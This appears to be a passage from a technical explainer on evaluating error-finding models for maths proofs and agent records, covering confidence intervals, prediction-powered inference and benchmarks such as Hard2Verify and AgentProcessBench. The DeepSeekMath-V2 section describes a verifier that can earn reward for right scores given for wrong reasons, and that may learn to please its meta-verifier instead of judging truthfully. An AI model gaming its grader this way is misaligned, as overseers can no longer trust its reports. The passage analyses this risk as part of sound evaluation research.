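Omni-MATH has 759 flawed solutions and 241 correct ones. If a model is right on 80% of each, both square brackets equal 0.5, and the variance is 0.25 × (0.16/759 + 0.16/241) = 0.00022. The standard error is the square root of this, about 1.5 points, and the 95% interval is ±1.96 standard errors, or ±2.9 points. About three-quarters of the variance comes from the 241 correct solutions, so labelling more flawed solutions would do little to narrow the interval.

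The table gives the same calculation for all four subsets.

| Subset | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions | 95% interval at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | ±3.9 |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | ±2.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | ±2.6 |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | ±2.9 |
| Average of the four F1s | – | – | ±1.5 |

GSM8K has 12% of the solutions but contributes about 42% of the variance of the average, because all four subsets count equally.

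The interval widens when the two accuracies are unequal, because F1 depends more on the lower one. For Zheng and colleagues' PRM, whose accuracies on GSM8K are 53.1% and 95.3%, the interval is about ±5.7 points. The interval also widens for smaller groups of solutions. Omni-MATH has only 50 correct solutions written by Llama models, so a test limited to Llama's solutions there would have an interval of about ±6 points at 80% accuracy.

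These intervals assume that the solutions are independent. If a test has three solutions per problem, and a model's results on solutions to the same problem have a correlation of 0.3, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, which makes the interval about 26% wider. The intervals also cover only random error, so they don't account for any mistakes in the expert labels.

### Comparing two models on the same solutions

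In the comparison by Rahman and colleagues, the PRM trained with step voting scored 67.5 and the one trained with reference answers scored 66.4. If both accuracies are about 67.5% on every subset, the standard error of one score is about 0.9 points. If the two scores are also independent, the standard error of their difference is 0.9 × √2, or about 1.3 points. The 95% interval for the difference is then 1.1 ± 2.5 points, so either PRM could be better.

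Both PRMs judged the same solutions, so their scores aren't independent. An unusually hard set of solutions would lower both scores. A paired test removes this shared variation by using only the solutions on which one PRM is right and the other is wrong.

Suppose two models judge the same 1,000 solutions, and each is right on about 70%. Only model A is right on 65 solutions, and only model B is right on 40, so A leads by 2.5 percentage points. The paired calculation uses these 105 solutions and gives a standard error of about √105 / 1,000, or 1.0 point. The 95% confidence interval is therefore ±2.0 points, and A's lead is statistically significant. If the two scores came from separate sets of 1,000 solutions, the interval would be ±4.0 points and the result would be inconclusive.

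For an average of four F1s, it's easier to estimate the interval by resampling, a method called the *bootstrap*. The researcher draws problems at random from each subset, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates each model's average F1 and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. Drawing whole problems keeps solutions to the same problem together. Pan and colleagues did the equivalent for EgoIntent by resampling whole videos 2,000 times.

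The 1.1-point difference between Rahman and colleagues' PRMs might not be statistically significant even in a paired test. Its standard error would have to be below 0.56 points, which requires a correlation of at least 0.81 between the two PRMs' results. For the correlation to be that high, exactly one PRM can be right on no more than about 8% of the solutions. The two averages don't show whether this is true, but anyone with the PRMs' predictions could check it in minutes.

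A significant result would still apply only to these two trained PRMs, because random differences between training runs could also produce a one-point gap. Showing that one labelling method is better would require training several PRMs with each.

### Stretching a small set of expert labels

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a small expert-labelled sample with many model-made labels, which can give a more precise estimate of the score than the sample alone. A critic labels a large set of solutions, and experts label a small random sample from the same source. The researcher uses the expert-labelled sample to estimate how far the critic's labels shift the score, then subtracts that shift.

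Let s be 1 if a PRM's prediction matches the expert label and 0 otherwise. Let s̃ be the same for the critic's label. With N solutions labelled only by the critic and n labelled by both, the estimate of the PRM's true accuracy is

θ̂ = (average of s̃ over the N solutions) + (average of s − s̃ over the n solutions)

In an invented example, a critic labels 10,000 solutions, and the PRM matches its labels on 78%. Experts and the critic both label another 400 random solutions, with these results:

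| | PRM matches the critic | PRM doesn't match the critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM matches the experts | 260 | 20 | 280 |
| PRM doesn't match the experts | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Total | 308 | 92 | 400 |

On these 400, the PRM scores 77% against the critic and 70% against the experts, so the critic's labels overstate its score by 7 points. The corrected estimate is 78 − 7 = 71%.

Without the correction, the result would be 78% ± 0.8 points, a very narrow interval that probably misses the true value. For comparison, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, treated predictions as true labels in several real applications, and the resulting interval missed the true value in every one.

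The corrected estimate has an interval of ±4.1 points, compared with ±4.5 for the 400 expert labels alone. That is a small gain for 10,000 extra labels. With a less reliable critic, the correction can even add more noise than the extra labels remove. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the critic's labels a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the weighted estimate in this form:

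θ̂ = λ × (average of s̃ over the N solutions) + (average of s − λs̃ over the n solutions)

A weight of 0 leaves out the critic, and a weight of 1 gives the original estimate. Any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased result, even if the critic is biased. The best weight in the example is about 0.6, which gives 0.6 × 78 + (70 − 0.6 × 77) = 70.6%, with an interval of ±3.7 points. Reaching that precision without the critic would require about 590 expert labels instead of 400.

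F1 needs an extra step because it isn't a simple average. The researcher can apply the method separately to estimate the share of solutions that are flawed, the share that are flawed and have their first error correctly located, and the share that are correct and passed as correct. These three estimates give the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, from which F1 is calculated. The bootstrap can give a confidence interval for it.

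The expert sample must be random. If experts label only the solutions on which two critics disagree, the sample excludes mistakes that both critics share. Discarding solutions on which experts disagree causes a similar problem, because a critic's error may be smaller on the remaining solutions than on the full set.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of correct and false acceptance into the estimate. In the example, the critic's labels agree with the PRM on 260 of its 280 correct predictions (92.9%) and 48 of its 120 wrong ones (40%). If the same rates hold for the 10,000 solutions, the PRM's accuracy is (78 − 40) / (92.9 − 40) = 71.9%. The rates can differ between models and kinds of problem, so rates measured on one PRM may give the wrong correction for another.

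### How many expert labels can this save?

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between s and s̃, meaning how closely the critic's verdicts on the PRM follow the experts'. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method of this kind can make n expert labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many the critic adds. In the example, ρ² is 0.33, so even unlimited critic labels would make the 400 expert labels worth only about 600.

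Dorner and colleagues then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when a judge's verdicts on a model are right no more often than the model itself is, so the judge's labels can at best double the value of the expert labels. This situation is common when researchers test a new model that may be better than any available judge.

High agreement with experts doesn't get around the limit. Suppose a PRM is wrong on 100 of 1,000 solutions, and a critic's verdicts on its predictions are right for 900. The saving depends on where the critic's 100 mistakes fall:

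- If the critic catches all 100 PRM errors but also rejects 100 right predictions, each expert label is worth up to 1.8.
- If it misses 50 errors and rejects 50 right predictions, each is worth up to 1.25.
- If it accepts every prediction, its labels add nothing.

The critic's agreement with the experts is 90% in all three cases.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the best possible gain from yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two, except when the strongest models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it was often far below two. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the gain somewhat, to slightly above two for a model about 5 percentage points less accurate than the judge. Earlier applications of the method that Dorner and colleagues reviewed rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

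The limit is looser when the judge is clearly better than the model under test. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, the maximum gain rises from two to four. A strong reasoning model could save many expert labels in a test of a small PRM. First-error localisation also gives judges a slight advantage, because a judge can correctly reject a PRM's answer even when the judge's own choice of step is wrong. But the judge and the PRM do the same task, so a team testing the best available error-finder can't expect to find a much better judge.

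Researchers can estimate how many expert labels they need before collecting any. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this and warns that treating predictions as true labels leads to samples that are too small. To measure an accuracy of about 70% to within 3 points, a team would need about 900 expert labels without a critic, or about 600 with the critic from the example and plenty of its labels.

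Confirming a small difference takes far more expert labels than confirming a large one. Suppose the true gap between Rahman and colleagues' two PRMs is 1.1 points and their results have a correlation of 0.5. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that gap would need about 18,000 expert-labelled solutions with ProcessBench's mix of problems, more than five times as many as ProcessBench has. Even if a critic could halve that number, at least three experts would have to read each of the remaining 9,000 solutions under ProcessBench's rules.

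## What changes when the solutions are hard proofs or agent records?

Most of the labels described so far depend on a final answer. Rollouts are counted as successes by their final answers, and ProcessBench's experts could look again at a solution they had passed if its answer turned out to be wrong. Proofs can't be checked this way because the problem states the conclusion, so a flawed proof can end with the same line as a sound one.

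Expert labels also take longer. An expert has to decide whether each claim follows and whether the writer has justified it well enough, often in a solution that takes a different route from the official one. Hard2Verify's graders needed 90 minutes for an average olympiad response. Few people may be qualified to label research mathematics. The questions in First Proof, a test of AI systems on research problems, came from mathematicians' own work, and *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that the same mathematicians graded the answers.

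The first error can be a poor target in a long proof, because model-written proofs often contain minor slips before the real failure. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong and colleagues had experts read to the end and mark the first *fatal* error, one that invalidates the whole argument, separately from slips that a small correction would fix. If a proof has a harmless arithmetic slip at step 1 and assumes its own conclusion at step 6, the first fatal error is at step 6, but Hard2Verify's strict grading would mark step 1. *FaithSieve* (2026) defines the first error as the earliest step that makes the proof mathematically unreliable, which is probably also step 6 in this example.

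### First-error scores on Hard2Verify

In Hard2Verify, 78.5% of the responses are to open-ended problems, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models on Hard2Verify in 2025, using the same localisation F1 as ProcessBench.

| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | – | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
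| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |

The 72-billion-parameter PRM lost 41 points. The problems are harder than ProcessBench's, stronger models wrote the solutions, and the graders marked unjustified steps as wrong. Any of these could have contributed to the drop, and the scores don't show how much each did. Pandit and colleagues describe the PRMs as worse than random guessing, but they assume that guessing would be right on half of each group. Picking a random step in a nine-step solution would locate the error about one time in nine.

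GPT-5's published averages imply that it located 99 of the 158 errors and passed 33 of the 42 sound responses. With so few sound responses, the 95% interval around its score of 69.7 is about ±7 points. The prompt matters almost as much. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first "incorrect" as the answer, GPT-5 rose to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 62.8, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

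Nobody seems to have reported a newer first-error F1 on Hard2Verify, although much stronger models have appeared since. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, used the same solutions to measure how many flawed solutions a checker can reject while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the sound ones. Their system, OSVerify, has a model propose specific errors and then checks each proposal 16 times. With gpt-oss-120B it rejected 84.7% of the flawed solutions, against 69.2% when the same model voted 16 times on whole solutions. They chose the rejection thresholds on the test solutions themselves, which inflates both figures. If they used all 42 sound solutions, the 5% limit allowed two wrong rejections, which is compatible with a true wrong-rejection rate as high as 16%.

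The best recent evidence on frontier models comes from *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026). GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its score on them fell to 55.1 when its explanation also had to match the expert's, because it had often rejected a proof for a wrong or incomplete reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall score with explanations counted, at 65.1. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which another model's repeated checks disagreed, so these proofs are harder to judge than average.

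### Why weak checkers pass nearly everything

Llama-3.3-70B's score of 2.5 corresponds to passing 41 of 42 sound responses and locating 2 of 158 errors. Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern across the weaker models, which call nearly every step correct. As overall performance falls, accuracy therefore approaches 100% on correct steps and zero on wrong ones. Some frontier models also tend to accept flawed work. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones.

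The missed errors are often gaps in the reasoning rather than false statements. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about polynomials but proved it at only one point. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split an argument into cases and handled only one. Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, read the explanations of models that had accepted flawed proofs and found two kinds of error. Sometimes the model repeats the faulty reasoning and agrees with it, and sometimes it invents the missing argument and then judges the completed proof instead of the original. A capable model may be especially prone to the second error, much as its rollouts can recover from a wrong step.

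One of their prompts makes use of this habit by telling the model to repair the proof first and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. A search for complementary prompts produced a set of 12 with which gpt-oss-120B caught at least 135 of 140 known errors, though the strictest single prompt caught only 108. So the model could recognise most of the errors when prompted in the right way. GPT-5 Mini had written the descriptions of those errors using the reference proofs, and the researchers checked 15 of them. Strictness also causes false alarms, and individual prompts in the set wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. A separate ensemble, which accepts a proof if at least 8 of 12 checks accept it, kept much of the benefit with fewer false alarms.

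Longer reasoning helps more than extra votes from the same prompt. Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-20B's step-level score from 59.7 to 70.9 by letting it reason for longer, while a majority vote over up to 16 short attempts barely changed the score.

Training can also discourage a checker from approving every step. *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains a checker for prose proofs, bases most of the reward for a flawed proof on the share of correct steps recognised multiplied by the share of wrong steps recognised. If a proof has eight correct steps and two wrong ones, a checker that calls every step correct gets 80% of the labels right, but its step reward is 1 × 0 = 0. A checker that flags one of the two wrong steps, with no false alarms, gets a step reward of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

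### DeepSeekMath-V2: from expert scores to automatic ones

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a proof checker, first with expert labels and later without them. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, had a model write solutions, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. Complete and rigorous proofs scored 1, sound proofs with minor errors or omitted details scored 0.5, and fatally flawed proofs scored 0.

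They then trained a *verifier*, a model that writes an analysis of a proof's problems and ends with a score. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

1 − |s′ − s|

This reward does not depend on the verifier's analysis. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because step 4 assumes what it should prove. A verifier that wrongly flags a correct calculation at step 2, and therefore gives 0, still earns the full reward.

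To close this loophole, experts also graded a set of the verifier's analyses on whether the problems it named were real and whether they justified its score. Shao and colleagues trained a *meta-verifier* on these grades and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The false objection to step 2 now earns no reward, provided the meta-verifier identifies it as false.

On held-out proofs, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting the experts' scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier assigned these quality scores and had also supplied the reward for quality during training. The rise therefore shows that training increased the score it was designed to increase, but the analyses may have become more truthful or may just have become better at getting high scores from the meta-verifier. Testing on new proofs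 can't settle which, because the grader is the same. Experts could settle it by regrading a few hundred analyses from before and after training without knowing which were which.

The accuracy figure has a better reference because it compares the verifier with experts, but it covers only the score. It shows that the extra reward neither harmed nor improved scoring. The two results together could come from a verifier that gives the same scores for better reasons, or from one that gives the same scores for bad reasons that are more persuasive. Neither figure measures first-error localisation, because the scored proofs had no expert labels showing where they went wrong.

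As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find and human labelling slowed down. Shao and colleagues replaced it with this procedure:

- The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
- For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier votes several times on whether the problem is real.
- If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive the vote, the proof gets that score.
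- If no reported problem survives, the proof gets 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the dataset.

The last two rounds of training used no human labels, and the procedure supplied every new one. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they don't give the rate of agreement.

Repeated analysis works well on errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding an error, 16 analyses all miss it 19% of the time, and 64 all miss it 0.1% of the time. If the verifier never detects the error, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier is trained to accept the flawed argument as sound.

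Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade their most important results. The mathematicians judged that the final system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These grades are good evidence that the training improved proof writing. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs and the proof writer had been trained on that verifier's rewards.

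### Splitting a proof into modules

Reorganising a proof first can also make it easier to check. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as self-contained modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary prose. The model compares the rewrite with the original and corrects any differences, since a rewrite that repaired the proof would hide the error. It then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. A final model call selects the objections that matter and matches them to places in the original text.

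One of their examples is a model's solution to an IMO problem about a set S. An early proposition shows that S can't contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the proposition, but its members have different signs. The two statements are far apart in the original solution, but the lemma's module puts them side by side.

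On Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs per proof, this method and a plain model judge both found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the method's modules produced 28% fewer false reports per proof than the judge. These figures count all wrong steps, including those after the first error.

Barkallah and colleagues also built two test sets from labels that experts had already made for other reasons. For the first, they searched the preprint server arXiv for mathematics papers whose authors had posted a corrected version and named the faulty lemma or theorem. This gave 100 papers with 109 known errors. Even after eight runs, both methods missed about 40% of the errors.

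Authors have strong reasons to get such labels right, and they know the argument better than any hired annotator. But they report only the errors they know about and choose to mention. If a checker finds another real mistake in the same paper, it is counted as a false alarm, so the measured precision (the share of reported errors that match a label) is a lower bound. The labels are also coarse. "Lemma 5" may cover two pages, and a report that names the right lemma for the wrong reason counts as a success. The papers date from 2023 to 2025, so a model may have trained on a corrected version.

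The other set comes from First Proof's second round, in which two or three mathematicians refereed each AI-written proof. Their reports describe what is wrong as well as where. Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, which contain 24 errors in total. With GPT-5.5, a single run of the modular method found 66% of the errors with 77% precision, and the plain judge found 54% with 76% precision, so the modular method found about three more errors. GPT-5.5 also merged the referees' reports into labels and decided which predictions matched them, so its mistakes could affect every stage. Barkallah and colleagues treat this precision as a direct measurement because the referees looked for all errors, but referees can miss errors too.

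### An automatic grader that works on average

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) compared an automatic proof grader with experts. The grader uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark each proof out of 7, given the problem, a reference solution and grading guidelines. For 14 public models, the grader's average grades correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on a basic set of 30 problems and 0.93 on an advanced set. For 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced set was 0.87.

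Grading individual proofs is much harder. Luong and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 proofs into four categories, from correct to incorrect, with roughly equal numbers in each. The best model, o3, matched the expert category 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The models had no reference solution or guidelines, which explains some of the difference. Averaging explains much of the rest. If a grader is typically off by 2 points out of 7 on a single proof and its errors are independent, its average over 30 proofs is off by 2/√30, or 0.37 points, which is about 5% of the marks. The public models' expert scores on the advanced set ranged from 3% to 66%, so a grader can rank them well even if it is unreliable on any particular proof.

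A first-error label concerns a single proof, so the correlations do little to support it. They are also unaffected by a constant bias, such as giving every proof one point too many. Luong and colleagues found that their grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and marked down unusual but correct solutions. They recommend using it alongside human graders when individual grades have to be right.

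### What a Lean proof certifies

A proof that Lean accepts establishes the formal statement, but a prose proof of the same theorem can still be flawed.

Translating the prose proof into Lean step by step doesn't fully solve this. If the translator fills a gap in the prose, Lean accepts the result and the gap goes unnoticed. If Lean rejects a step, the prose may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the step may be correct but too large for Lean to complete without more detail. For much research mathematics, the definitions aren't in Lean's libraries yet, and formalising a result can take experts months or years. Z3 and Isabelle could label individual steps in FoVer's training data because the models had already written those steps formally.

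Lean is more useful for checking a specific claim that someone already suspects is wrong. A formal proof that the claim is false confirms the error, as long as the claim was translated faithfully. Someone still has to check that no earlier step is wrong. A formal disproof also can't confirm a gap, since a claim without a proper justification may still be true.

### When a model finds an error that experts missed

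Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify, using frontier models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint, which experts confirmed, but the main results survived the corrections. In an earlier version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 50 years, OSVerify found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. If a test set had used the earlier readings as labels, all of these discoveries would have counted as false alarms.

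Experts can still serve as the reference if they judge specific objections instead of searching for errors. This is easier for models, at least. gpt-oss-120B had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions to First Proof problems, and 0.90 when it judged one proposed error at a time. Experts probably benefit similarly, because they no longer have to search the whole argument. However, they might accept an objection that is plausible but mistaken. Hiding where each objection came from, and mixing in some known to be false, would show how often that happens.

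Which objections the experts see also matters. In an invented example, experts have labelled 100 proofs as error-free, but 12 of them contain errors. Model A reports 8 of these errors and model B reports 6, including 4 that both report. Each model also raises 10 false alarms. The table gives the share of proofs labelled error-free that each model passes.

| Reference labels | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
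| Original expert labels | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| Corrected after experts check A's reports | 89.1% | 87.0% |
| Corrected after experts check both models' reports | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| True labels | 88.6% | 88.6% |

B scores higher on the original labels because it finds fewer of the errors those labels missed. Correcting the labels by checking only A's reports puts A ahead, although the two models are equally good at accepting sound proofs. A fair correction therefore has to check reports from every model in the comparison.

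The overlap between the models also gives a rough estimate of how many missed errors neither model found. One model found 8, the other found 6, and 4 of these were the same. If their discoveries are independent, the total number of missed errors is about 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together they found 10, so about two remain. If the models tend to miss the same errors, they will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. A fresh expert reading of randomly chosen proofs that neither model flagged would guard against this.

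Some objections may eventually be too hard for any available expert to judge. A counterexample, a repeatable calculation or a formal refutation could still settle them. A disputed gap in the reasoning has no such test, so the accurate label for it may be "unresolved".

### When the steps are actions

An agent's record contains searches, commands and messages to users, and a step can be wrong without containing a false statement. *AgentProcessBench* has human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 records of agents that answered questions, used software tools or served customers. A step gets +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. The first error is the first step labelled −1.

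In one record, the agent accepts a user's claim when it should have used a tool to check it. This step gets −1 even if the reply looks fine in isolation and the claim is true. Opening a valid web address that returns an error gets 0, because the agent couldn't have known it would fail. Later steps that depend on a mistake also get −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to an unrelated task. Correcting a mistake gets +1, but some actions, such as deleting an important file, can't be undone.

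The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly and gave the right first error, or correctly reported none, for 65.8% of the records. The second figure is plain accuracy. A model that never reported an error might score around 40% on it, because agents completed the task in 472 of the 1,000 records and some of those contain wrong steps. Several small open models scored between 37% and 46%. The tested models favoured the +1 label, as proof checkers do, and had particular trouble with neutral steps. It may not be clear whether a search was useful until the agent uses its result several steps later.

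The annotators saw labels from three models while they worked, along with official solutions. To test whether the models' labels had influenced them, a separate group labelled 100 of the records without seeing those labels. The new group matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps, compared with 89.1% agreement between the original annotators. *AgentProcessBench* concludes that the models' suggestions mostly made the work easier and introduced little bias. But the suggestions could also explain the five-point gap, if they pulled the original annotators towards the same answers. Comparing both groups' labels with the models' would help to settle this, because biased annotators should agree with the models more often than the new group does.
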